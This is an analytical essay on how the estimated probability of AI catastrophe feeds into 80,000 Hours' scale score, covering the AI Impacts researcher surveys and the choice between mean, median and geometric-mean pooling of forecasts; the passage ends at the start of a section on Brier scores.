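# Choosing which probability of AI catastrophe to use when estimating the scale of the problem

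## How a probability of catastrophe becomes a scale score

Cause prioritisation compares the world's problems to find where an extra year of work or an extra dollar would do the most good. Charitable funders do it when they decide which fields to support, and career advisers do it when they suggest what people should work on. They compare problems partly by scale, which is how much better the world would be if a problem went away. For malaria or cancer, an estimate of scale can start from the number of people who fall ill and die. No such counts exist for the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone or take control of the future away from people, so an estimate of its scale starts from a probability.

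People in the field call the probability of AI catastrophe p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as shorthand for a best guess, and adds that no scientific method can determine the odds. Published guesses run from far below 1% to above 90%. Anyone scoring the scale of AI risk has to pick one of these guesses, and the choice directly affects the score.

### Why the three factors multiply

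Scale is one part of a three-part framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. That funder now operates as Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* still lists the same criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, worked out a quantitative version for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact. His version renames importance as scale and tractability as solvability, and it makes each factor a ratio:

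- Scale is the amount of good that comes from solving each percentage point of the problem.
- Solvability is how many percentage points of the problem go away when resources grow by 1%.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker or dollar enlarges the total resources.

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra person or dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2016) put the same thing in calculus in a talk. If V is value, P the share of the problem solved and W the total work so far, then

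dV/dW = (dV/dP) × (dP / (dW/W)) × (1/W).

He called the step "mathematically trivial" because it only adds terms that cancel out. He defended it by arguing that people find the separate pieces easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

Suppose a problem has a 1% chance of ending humanity, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling that workforce would remove a hundredth of the risk. The second thousand people would then lower the probability of extinction by one in 10,000, or by an average of one in ten million each. If the chance of extinction were 10% instead, with the same workforce and the same difficulty, each of them would lower it by an average of one in a million.

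The answer is therefore directly proportional to scale. Solvability usually varies less, on Cotton-Barratt's account. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he modelled research on problems of unknown difficulty and found that an extra dollar is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z the money spent so far and k a measure of tractability. This matched the three-factor framework, which he had not set out to reproduce, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. In his model k depends on the logarithm of how much more work a solution might need, so even a bad guess about difficulty will rarely change the result by more than a factor of ten or so. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar argument and notes that one problem can easily exceed another 300-fold in scale.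 Because the value of an extra dollar is proportional to B, a probability of catastrophe that is ten times too high makes the work look ten times too valuable.

The framework suits problems with diminishing returns, where each additional worker achieves less than the last, and especially those where returns diminish logarithmically. For problems with constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage.

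### The 80,000 Hours rubric

Problems differ so widely on each factor that raw numbers are awkward to handle. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor gets a score on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the user adds the three scores. Scale scores run from 0 to 16. These are some of the rows:

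| Scale score | Reduction in the risk of extinction | Healthy years of life saved each year | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | (blank) | Eliminate the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | Eliminate extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | Increase aid by a third and spend it on cash transfers |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | Identify all risky asteroids |
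| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | Save 3 lives |

Two other columns express the same steps in terms of world economic output and income for the poorest 2 billion people. When a problem has effects in several columns, 80,000 Hours advises using the one with the largest effect. For AI, that will nearly always be the extinction risk column, whose full heading also includes an "increase in the expected value of the future".

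The invented problem above can serve as a check. It scores 14 for scale because its risk is 1%, 6 for neglectedness because it has 1,000 workers, and 4 for solvability because doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem, for a total of 24. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 24 means one extra person reduces existential risk by 0.00001%, the same one in ten million as above.

Comparisons across a row of the rubric are much less reliable than comparisons down a column. Under the rubric, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as ending extreme poverty, which a reader who gives little weight to people not yet born will find absurd. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, on which the effects on future generations matter most, and it describes the exchange rates between columns as judgement calls and "extremely uncertain". It also warns that the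 article and its yardsticks are "not fully up-to-date with our latest thinking", though it stands by the broad ideas. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the organisation believes today about poverty or cancer. They are better for showing how far apart two probabilities of catastrophe are, because that comparison stays within a single column.

### The formula

The extinction column follows a simple rule. Each factor of ten is worth two points, so the score S for a risk reduction of p must have the form S = a + 2 log10(p), with a constant a still to find. The bottom row fixes it. A reduction of 0.0000001% is one in a billion, whose logarithm is −9, and it scores 0. Hence 0 = a − 18, and

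S = 18 + 2 log10(p).

For p = 0.1, the logarithm is −1 and the score is 16, which matches the top row. Applying the formula to AI means taking p as the probability that AI causes the catastrophe and assuming that solving the problem would reduce that probability to zero.

| Probability of catastrophe | Score from the formula | Score with the ceiling of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 | 16 |
| 25% | 16.8 | 16 |
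| 10% | 16 | 16 |
| 5% | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 3% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1% | 14 | 14 |
| 0.38% | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 12 |

Doubling a probability adds 0.6 of a point wherever one starts, and tripling it adds a little under one.

As the last column of the table shows, the published scale is capped at 16, so estimates of 10% and 50% get the same score, although solving the problem would do five times as much good if the risk were 50% rather than 10%. 80,000 Hours says the 0-to-16 range is meant to make the scores easy to read, and the arithmetic doesn't require a cap. Without it, a certain catastrophe would score 18. Uncapped scores are better for comparing high estimates with each other, but someone using the published rubric would record the capped score.

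The assumption that a solution removes all of p may be wrong. *ITN 201*, an essay on mistakes in rough calculations of this kind, points out that present-day work may be able to address only part of a problem, and recommends reducing the importance score accordingly. If people could remove at most half of a 10% risk, the relevant p would be 5% and the score would be 15.4.

A similar mistake arises when the scale score and the neglectedness score describe different problems, which is why 80,000 Hours tells users to assess the two together. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, the dangers from AI include both people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power, but the estimate of around 1,000 workers covers only AI alignment and control (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to contain them if they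 do not). Dividing a probability that covers every danger from AI by that workforce alone would make the work look more valuable than it is.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference of 4 or more between two problems' total scores, and regards a difference of 3 or less as a close call. By that standard, raising the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 10% could not settle a comparison alone, because it adds only two points to the total, but raising it from 0.38% to 50% could, because it adds 4.2. Scale can also largely determine a ranking. In a reply to OmariZi in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a member of 80,000 Hours explained that the organisation rated AI and factory farming about equally on the other two factors but put the scale of AI 100 to 1,000 times higher.

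### What the probability is a probability of

The formula takes any number between 0 and 1, whatever event the number describes, and published estimates describe several.

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if some people survive. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 definition, as cited in *Extinction of the human species*, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers simply equating existential catastrophe with human extinction, but finds at least two problems with doing so.

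Disempowerment is the form of existential catastrophe that matters most in the debate about AI. It means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, with or without mass death. Surveys often combine it with extinction in a single question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 5% does not show how much of that probability is for outcomes in which anyone dies.

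Global catastrophe has no single agreed definition. Forecasters need an event that a referee could verify, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a threshold of deaths: more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must die by its end. A war that killed 99% of people would meet that threshold, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. For someone who counts future generations, the difference between 99% and 100% is enormous. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the threshold. A probability of global catastrophe can therefore be higher or lower than the probability the formula requires, and using it unchanged assumes that the two are equal.

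### Four choices behind the number

Choosing a single p requires deciding whose estimate to use, which event it covers and by what date, which baseline to measure from, and which average to take when many people have given estimates.

Groups give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed its estimates much over four months of discussion. The gap can be even wider with a self-selected audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Their median answer before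 the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Using the middle of the band, the scale scores are 17.4 and 15.4, a two-point difference that corresponds to a factor of ten in probability.

The choice of date can change the score as much as the choice of group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If we treat those figures as probabilities of extinction, they score 14, 15.4 and 16. The baseline is easier to overlook, because forecasters seldom say whether their estimates already account for future efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

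The score also depends on which average is used. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and a minority of very high answers can pull it far above what most people said. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If someone who said 50% had said 99% instead, the mean would have risen but the median would have stayed the same. The same answers therefore give a score of 16.4 using the mean or 15.4 using the median.

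## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% come from one question in the third of four surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The series suits someone looking for a probability to put into the formula because it records the views of thousands of AI researchers and its questions have hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

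### Who took part

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the December 2024 round, whose results were published in September 2026. The first two rounds went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted everyone whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. Adding venues probably had little effect on the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample on several questions and found very similar opinions.

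According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations for the 2024 round to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580. With response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, the results may have non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not.

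To cover many topics in about 15 minutes, AI Impacts shows each respondent only part of the questionnaire and sends most questions to a random subset of people, sometimes as few as 5%. This is why only 149 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered the general question about extinction. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, so critics are mistaken to read such small numbers as a sign that most people refused to answer. Random assignment also makes it easy to compare different wordings of a question. The groups that receive each version differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

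### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent gets the first question, in which they assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each answer is therefore a scenario-conditional estimate, a probability that assumes something else happens first.

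Later in the questionnaire, each respondent gets one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this. The second adds "within the next 100 years". The third asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it. In 2023, about half the respondents received the general version and about a quarter received each of the others.

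In 2016, AI Impacts used only the "extremely bad" question, and the median was 5%. These are the later results:

| Round | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment, general | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | The same, from loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
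| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, general | not given | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2024 | The three variants combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

The 2024 rows come from press accounts, which do not separate the 100-year and loss-of-control versions of the question. Portfolio reports the means and the median for the general question. The Czech technology site smartmania.cz reports the median of 10% and the figure of 1,489 people.

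The extinction-or-disempowerment questions fit the formula better than most, because they come close to the definition of an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the stated probability, partly because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. Readers who think disempowerment destroys as much value as extinction can ignore this distinction. A reader who thinks half of the stated probability covers outcomes far less bad than extinction would halve p, which lowers the score by 0.6 points.

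Limiting the question to the next 100 years makes little difference. In 2023 the mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, so respondents as a group placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within a century. This is to be expected, since in aggregate they gave machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. A commenter under a forum copy of *AI Impacts Survey*, a long discussion of the 2023 results, thought it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lay more than 100 years away.

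### Why the median doubled in 2024

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The two averages behave so differently because people answer in round numbers. Every median in the table is exactly 5% or 10%. When answers cluster on a few values, the median stays at one of them until the middle-ranked answer moves to the next, so it rises in jumps rather than gradually.

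The combined median in 2024 only just reached 10%. Portfolio reports that, across the three variants, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If about 20 of the 1,489 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the version. The top figure must belong to the loss-of-control version, since no other version had a median of 10%, and a drop of two percentage points in that figure would have lowered the median too.

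The median can also stay the same when respondents' answers change. From 2022 to 2023, the share of respondents who put at least 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5% because both shares were below half.

The mean answer rose from 16.6% in 2023, weighting that year's three variants by their numbers of respondents, to 18.2% in 2024. If answers were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, the standard error of the difference (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce) is about 0.8 percentage points. The rise of 1.6 points is about twice that, so it is probably real but small. Other answers in the questionnaire are consistent with a small change. The share who would feel most optimistic with slower AI progress was about 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to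 9%. Support for giving more priority to safety research rose from 70% to 72%.

### How much the wording matters

Wording has its most striking effect in these surveys on forecast dates. AI Impacts asks some people when machine intelligence will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. In the 2024 round, the forecasts gave an even chance of this by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. In 2023 the gap was almost 70 years, from 2047 to 2116. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

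Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows a series on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these examples may lead people to give later dates. Some people may also think of the year when employers will adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

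A simpler change to the question also has a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the 2023 respondents for the probability of machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half for the year in which the probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, discussed the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

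The questions about catastrophe have the same problem, though less severely. Any catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the loss-of-control question describes a narrower event and should get the lower probability. It got the higher one in both rounds for which separate figures exist. In 2023 the mean was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances, a difference of more than two and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. People often judge an outcome more probable when its description includes a cause, and this may be an example.

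The inconsistency matters for choosing p. AI Impacts argues that if one random group gives at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk, the whole population presumably gives at least 5% to the broad version. That inference is reasonable, but it also applies to the loss-of-control question, where the median was 10%. It implies that researchers in 2023 already put at least 10% on extinction or disempowerment from all causes, even though those asked about this directly said 5%. We can't tell from the data which group came closer to what researchers believe, which is a further reason not to treat the step from 5% to 10% in 2024 as new information.

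By contrast, the "extremely bad" question produced a lower mean than the general question in 2023, 9% compared with 16.2%. It should have produced a higher one, because it covers at least as many disasters and assumes that machine intelligence arrives. Respondents may have given lower numbers because they had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, so a high number for disaster would have left less for the rest.

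Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way at all. The figures above support part of this complaint, since a question devoted to extinction or disempowerment produced a higher mean than one that mentioned extinction as an example of the worst of several outcomes. But the medians for the two questions were the same, and over a third of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10% even when they had to weigh it against the good ones. AI Impacts also points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the word "extinction" appeared.

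Asking researchers what worries them, rather than how likely a catastrophe is, gives a much less alarming picture. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These results are consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. A ranking of worries can't be used in the formula, which requires a probability.

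### Whether people who write 5% mean 5%

All three versions of the extinction question ask for a percentage, which some critics believe inflates the answers. They think researchers have little practice with very small probabilities, so those asked for a number between 0 and 100 write 5 to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", when their real belief would be closer to 0.01% or even one in a hundred million.

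An experiment by Karger and colleagues supports this worry. They gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. The participants were college graduates, not AI specialists. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, and if the low answers reflected what people really believed, the scale score would drop by almost 12 points. A median of 5% would then score a little under 4, about the same as the rubric's example of identifying all risky asteroids.

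AI Impacts first replies that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. This rules out careless rounding as the explanation. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that many respondents have no number in mind until they fill in the form, in which case the form's scale partly determines their answer.

Its next argument concerns the high answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% and 50% mean. The 2024 figures allow a rough test. If everyone who gave less than 10% meant zero, the combined median would still be 10%, because 51% of respondents gave at least that much. Even if everyone who gave less than 25% meant zero, the 26% who gave 25% or more would contribute at least 0.26 × 25% = 6.5 percentage points to the mean. A probability of 6.5% scores 15.6.

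To bring the mean down to 0.1%, then, a critic must argue that people who wrote 25%, 50% or 90% also meant a tiny probability. That is hard to believe of so many researchers with mathematical training, though some may write 50% when they mean they have no idea. The 2023 median is more sensitive to how small answers are interpreted, because fewer than half the respondents to the general question gave 10% or more. If every smaller answer had meant zero, the median would have been zero too.

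AI Impacts adds that, to its knowledge, the effect that Karger and colleagues found has appeared only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. Both points are fair. The lightning example can lower an answer just as a scale from 0 to 100 can raise it. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so it does not show which change lowered the answers.

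AI Impacts' last reply is weaker. It argues that if people lowered their estimates after thinking about other rare events, then those who have thought most about advanced AI should give lower estimates, but in its data they give similar or slightly higher ones. These researchers may think most about the subject because it already worried them, so their estimates don't show how more thought would change other people's. Thinking a lot about AI is also different from comparing its risks with those of rare events such as lightning strikes.

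Another result from the same survey partly supports the critics. Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that a worried minority does not drive the headline figure. But it also means that people who have hardly considered the question typically answer 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Many respondents may therefore have given a first impression.

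AI Impacts could test this directly by showing the lightning example to a random half of the respondents and comparing the two groups' answers. This would take little extra work, since it already assigns wordings at random. Until someone runs this test, a large effect of format on AI researchers remains possible, though the distribution of the 2024 answers makes an effect of anything like six orders of magnitude unlikely.

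### The scores

Putting each result into S = 18 + 2 log10(p), without the ceiling, gives the following:

| Round and question | Score from the median | Score from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, extremely bad outcome | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| 2023, extinction or disempowerment, general | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| 2023, the same, within 100 years | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| 2023, the same, from loss of control | 16 | 16.6 |
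| 2024, extinction or disempowerment, general | 16 | 16.5 |

The whole table spans 1.2 points, which corresponds to a factor of about four in probability. The effects of question wording therefore make these surveys a poor source of exact percentages but have a limited effect on a logarithmic score. This use roughly matches the advice of AI Impacts, which sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer study. The surveys also show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, whether the median is 5% or 10%.

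The table cannot correct for the age of the answers. The latest date from December 2024 and were over 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Expectations can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the even-odds date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment barely changed over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%, so expecting machine intelligence sooner does not necessarily mean giving a higher probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024, about a third preferred slower progress. The questions and samples differ, and support for slowing down is not a probability estimate, but the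 contrast is a reason to expect that the same survey might produce a higher p today.

A higher answer would change the uncapped score only slightly. If the mean had risen by half since 2024, to about 27%, the score would be 16.9. The score on 80,000 Hours' published scale would not change, because the 2024 answers already score the maximum of 16 with either average.

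## Mean, median or geometric mean: pooling one group's answers

In the 2023 survey, the mean and median answers to the general question gave scale scores one point apart. Forecasters use "pooling" to mean combining many people's probabilities into one number. Many of them prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which can be lower than both the mean and the median. The choice depends on what one believes about the respondents and on what the pooled number is for.

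### Three averages of one panel

Take an invented panel of five people who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%.

The arithmetic mean, (p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n, is 86.1% / 5, or 17.2%, and the median is 5%. (With an even number of answers, the median is the midpoint of the middle two.)

For the geometric mean of odds, one first converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. The pooled odds O are the nth root of the product of all the odds:

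O = (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n).

If O is the geometric mean of the panel's odds, the pooled probability is O / (1 + O). The panel's odds are 0.00100, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 2.33. Their product is about 0.000000138, and the fifth root of that is O = 0.0425, which gives a probability of 4.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

The table shows what happens to each average, and to its uncapped score, when one person gives a more extreme answer.

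| Method | Original panel | Lowest answer 0.00001% instead of 0.1% | Highest answer 99% instead of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% (16.5) | 17.2% (16.5) | 23.0% (16.7) |
| Median | 5% (15.4) | 5% (15.4) | 5% (15.4) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1% (15.2) | 0.7% (13.7) | 8.2% (15.8) |

The 70% answer contributes 14 of the 17.2 percentage points in the mean, which would be 4.0% without it. No low answer can lower the mean as much, because an answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it. Forecasts of dates are lopsided in the same way, since a future event can't be less than zero years away. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when there would be an even chance of a single, broadly capable AI system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer was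 50 years and the mean was 106.

The geometric mean of odds responds to ratios instead. If one of n people divides their odds by F, the score falls by about 2 log10(F) / n. Going from 0.1% to 0.00001% divides the odds by about 10,000, which lowers the score by 1.6 points in a panel of five. In a survey of 1,000 people, one such change would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point, but if a tenth of them made the same change, the score would fall by 0.8 points.

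An answer of exactly 0% makes both the product and the pooled probability zero, whatever everyone else said. Anyone using this method on a survey must therefore replace zeros with small positive numbers, and their choice of number affects the result. If the lowest panel member had answered 0%, replacing that answer with 0.1% would give a score of 15.2, while using 0.00001% would give 13.7.

People can also use a geometric mean by accident. Scale scores are logarithms, so averaging them amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. The panel's individual scores are 12, 14, 15.4, 16 and 17.7, and their average is 15.0, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. Anyone who wants the ordinary mean has to average the probabilities first and then convert the result to a scale score.

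### When the mean is right

Suppose one of the five people is right and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, which adds up to 17.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this model to defend the mean.

The model also fits the purpose of a scale score. If preventing the catastrophe is worth V, removing a risk of p is worth pV. Averaging that value over the five possibilities gives the mean probability times V. Someone who used 4.1% instead would undervalue the work by a factor of about four. The low estimates add almost nothing to the total, so it hardly matters whether the most sceptical person says 0.1% or 0.00001%. If the 70% estimate has a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected loss is at least 14% of V whatever the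 other four people say, though a sceptic may feel that this ignores their view.

This reasoning works only for quantities proportional to p, and the expected time until catastrophe is not one of them. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 1%, both constant over time. The expected wait is 10 years on the first view and 100 on the second, an average of 55 years. That corresponds to an annual risk of 1.8%, far below the mean of 5.5%. Someone estimating how long civilisation will last should therefore average the durations. The scale formula uses a total probability, so the ordinary mean is appropriate there, provided the people deserve equal weight.

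The mean also keeps pooled probabilities consistent with each other. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean is one third for every event, as symmetry requires. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for every event, so the three probabilities add up to less than 100%. A researcher who used the geometric mean of odds to pool separately the probabilities of extinction, of disempowerment without extinction, and of neither could get the same inconsistency.

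One commenter suggests rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. But then the pooled probability of the first event rises from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because somebody asked about the other two. The discrepancy is small in this example, and I would not reject a method over it if it produced much better forecasts. Still, it shows that the geometric mean of odds can't be a general rule for combining beliefs.

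### Careless and extreme answers

The argument for the mean assumes that everyone is equally likely to be right, which is its weak point. Another comment on the same post describes ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in 10. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. The median is one in 100 million, and the geometric mean of odds is roughly one in 20 million.

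A reply keeps the same numbers but changes the question to whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out from the length of the sequence that this is extremely unlikely. The tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The best estimate is now close to the tenth person's, and the median is too low by a factor of millions. Because the answers are identical in the two cases, no formula that uses only the numbers can give a good estimate in both.

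Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, and we can rarely tell from a survey who thought hard before answering. This makes the median attractive, because a person who types 90 by mistake, or who picks an extreme number to send a message, affects it no more than anyone else on the same side of the middle.

But the median is just as insensitive to extreme answers that people have thought through. If 51 of 100 respondents say 1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 1%, for a score of 14. I would not say this group thinks the risk is 1%, because nearly half of it expects a catastrophe. The mean is 44.6%, for a score of 17.3.

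A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest. For the original panel, this gives 5.3% and a score of 15.5. Nearly all of the change comes from removing the 70%, even though one answer is dropped from each end. Anyone who does this is in effect deciding that the most worried person in the panel is not credible, and should be able to explain why.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

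The researcher Jaime Sevilla is the best-known advocate of this method in the debate about AI risk. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), he recommends it as the default, with some exceptions. He recommends the mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. When some answers are badly calibrated outliers, he recommends excluding them if possible and otherwise using a method that is less sensitive to them, such as the median.

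Part of the argument for the geometric mean of odds is a formal property called external Bayesianity, which means that pooling before or after an update on shared evidence gives the same result. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%, and then evidence arrives that both consider ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if not. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so their probabilities rise to 9.2% and 90.9%. The geometric mean of their odds, converted to a probability, rises from 9.1% to 50.1% in either order. With the mean of their probabilities, updating first gives 50.0%, while pooling first gives 25.5%, which the evidence raises to 77.4%.

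This objection to the mean assumes that the two people should still have equal weight after the evidence arrives. The person who gave 50% had more reason to expect the evidence, so that person should now get more weight. If that person's weight rises to about 83% and the other's falls to about 17%, the weighted mean is 77.4% in either order. I find this reply convincing. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer in either order only if the weights stay fixed as evidence comes in, and a person learning who is reliable would change them.

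A better argument for averaging log odds is that people with extreme forecasts may know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all watch the same stream of information but stop at different, unknown times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and in the simulation it usually did better than averaging probabilities. To apply this result to AI catastrophe, one would have to believe that the person who says 0.00001% has probably seen something that the person who says 1% has not.

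When people hold separate pieces of evidence, the mean, median and geometric mean can all be wrong. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability should be 10%, lower than either expert's estimate. If they had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. All three averages give 25% in both cases. A survey that records only final answers leaves out the starting points needed for this calculation.

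### Which method has forecast best

Researchers can compare pooling methods on questions whose answers are now known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

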